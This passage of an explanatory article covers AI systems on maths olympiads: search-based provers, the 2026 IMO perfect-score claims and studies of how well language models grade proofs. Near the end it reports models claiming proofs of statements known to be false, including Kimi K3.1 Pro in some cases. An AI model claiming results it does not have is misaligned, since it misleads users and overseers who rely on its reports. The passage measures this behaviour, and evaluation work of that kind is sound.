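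MaxProof, from the Chinese company MiniMax, adds a larger search. One model writes many candidate proofs, judges them, repairs the flawed ones and picks the best by comparing proofs in pairs. Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair* reports that the model scored 27 points on the 2025 IMO with one attempt per problem and 35 with the search. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the search raised its score from 26 to 36. The judging step is deliberately strict and rejects some good proofs to avoid accepting bad ones. This suits a search, which can generate more proofs to replace the good ones it rejects.

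In 2026, two Chinese companies reported full marks at the maths Olympiad. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, covers dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei claimed the same score for its system Celia. Of the 666 human contestants, seven scored the full 42 points.

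The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam, and they had a set time to submit their answers. RedNote said that the rules banned human help during testing and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. An investor, Deedy Das, also ran the problems on systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. His test is much weaker evidence because the olympiad didn't grade the answers.

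Only the outline of RedNote's method is public. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) reports that the team built an internal program around a branch of the model to generate proofs recursively and to evaluate and improve them with tools. A generate-and-verify system therefore earned the perfect score, and a single answer from the model may not be as good. As of mid-August, the promised technical report had not appeared, and the number of candidates and the rule for choosing among them remained unknown.

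### How well do models grade proofs?

A search that relies on a model's judgement is only as good as that judgement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge proofs. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and introduced errors that should lose a given number of points, for example by leaving a lemma unjustified. Two experts checked the resulting 48 proofs and marked them from 0 to 7, and the team compared the models' marks with theirs.

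Their main measure is the quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here *O*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the share of proofs that got mark *i* from the expert and *j* from the model. *E*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the expected share if the model gave out the same marks at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Suppose half the proofs deserve 7 and half deserve 0. A grader that gives every proof a 7 is right half the time, but its kappa is 0. A grader that swaps the two marks on a tenth of the proofs of each kind gets 0.8.

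The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. No model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. This second setting is closer to a real search, where the system doesn't have the solution. If the only marks were 0 and 7, a model with a kappa of 0.53 would give the wrong mark to nearly a quarter of the proofs.

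Asking the same model 16 times and taking the most common mark helped only a little. When the model had a reference solution, this improved agreement by about 5% over a single try. Repetition removes random slips, but it can't help when the model overlooks the same gap every time.

Ospanov and colleagues did better by changing the task. Their method first has a model write the strongest argument for each of the eight possible marks. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, returning more often to marks that look promising or that it has rarely examined. With 16 ratings per proof, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose to 0.63, from 0.46 with the best earlier grading prompt. The small model Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.41 to 0.57, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it can help to grade olympiad proofs but not proofs of new theorems.

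Models also tend to mark too generously, which harms a search. With that earlier prompt, from a 2025 grading study, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.3 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too harsh by 0.7. Dekoninck and colleagues saw the same generosity when they graded model-written proofs for the 2026 USAMO. They used three models as judges, with access to code for checking calculations. If the three marks were close together, the lowest counted. If not, each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted.

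| Marks from | Proofs by GPT-5.4 | Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

All three judges did well on the strongest proofs, which have few faults to find. On the weakest set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were 19 percentage points too high. It overrated Claude's proofs more than its own, so favouritism can't fully explain the error. The jury came within a percentage point of the human review on all three sets of proofs.

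That agreement looks better than what Ospanov and colleagues found, and the set-up accounts for some of the difference. The judges had marking schemes that people had heavily revised after the automatic versions proved too rigid. The reviewers could also read the jury's explanations before settling on a mark. For the two geometry problems, where models wrote pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had together found every flaw, so an error that all three judges missed would not show up in the table.

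Dekoninck and colleagues avoid the difficulty for one purpose, measuring how often models claim proofs they don't have. They ask a model to prove a statement that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to recognise whether the model claimed one, without following the mathematics. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 sampled responses, and three of the five disagreements turned out to be the human's mistakes.

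On the August 2026 set of false statements, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported that it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91. A weak checker is less dangerous when the model reports failure, because the checker receives fewer wrong proofs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best openly available model in the comparison, still sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.
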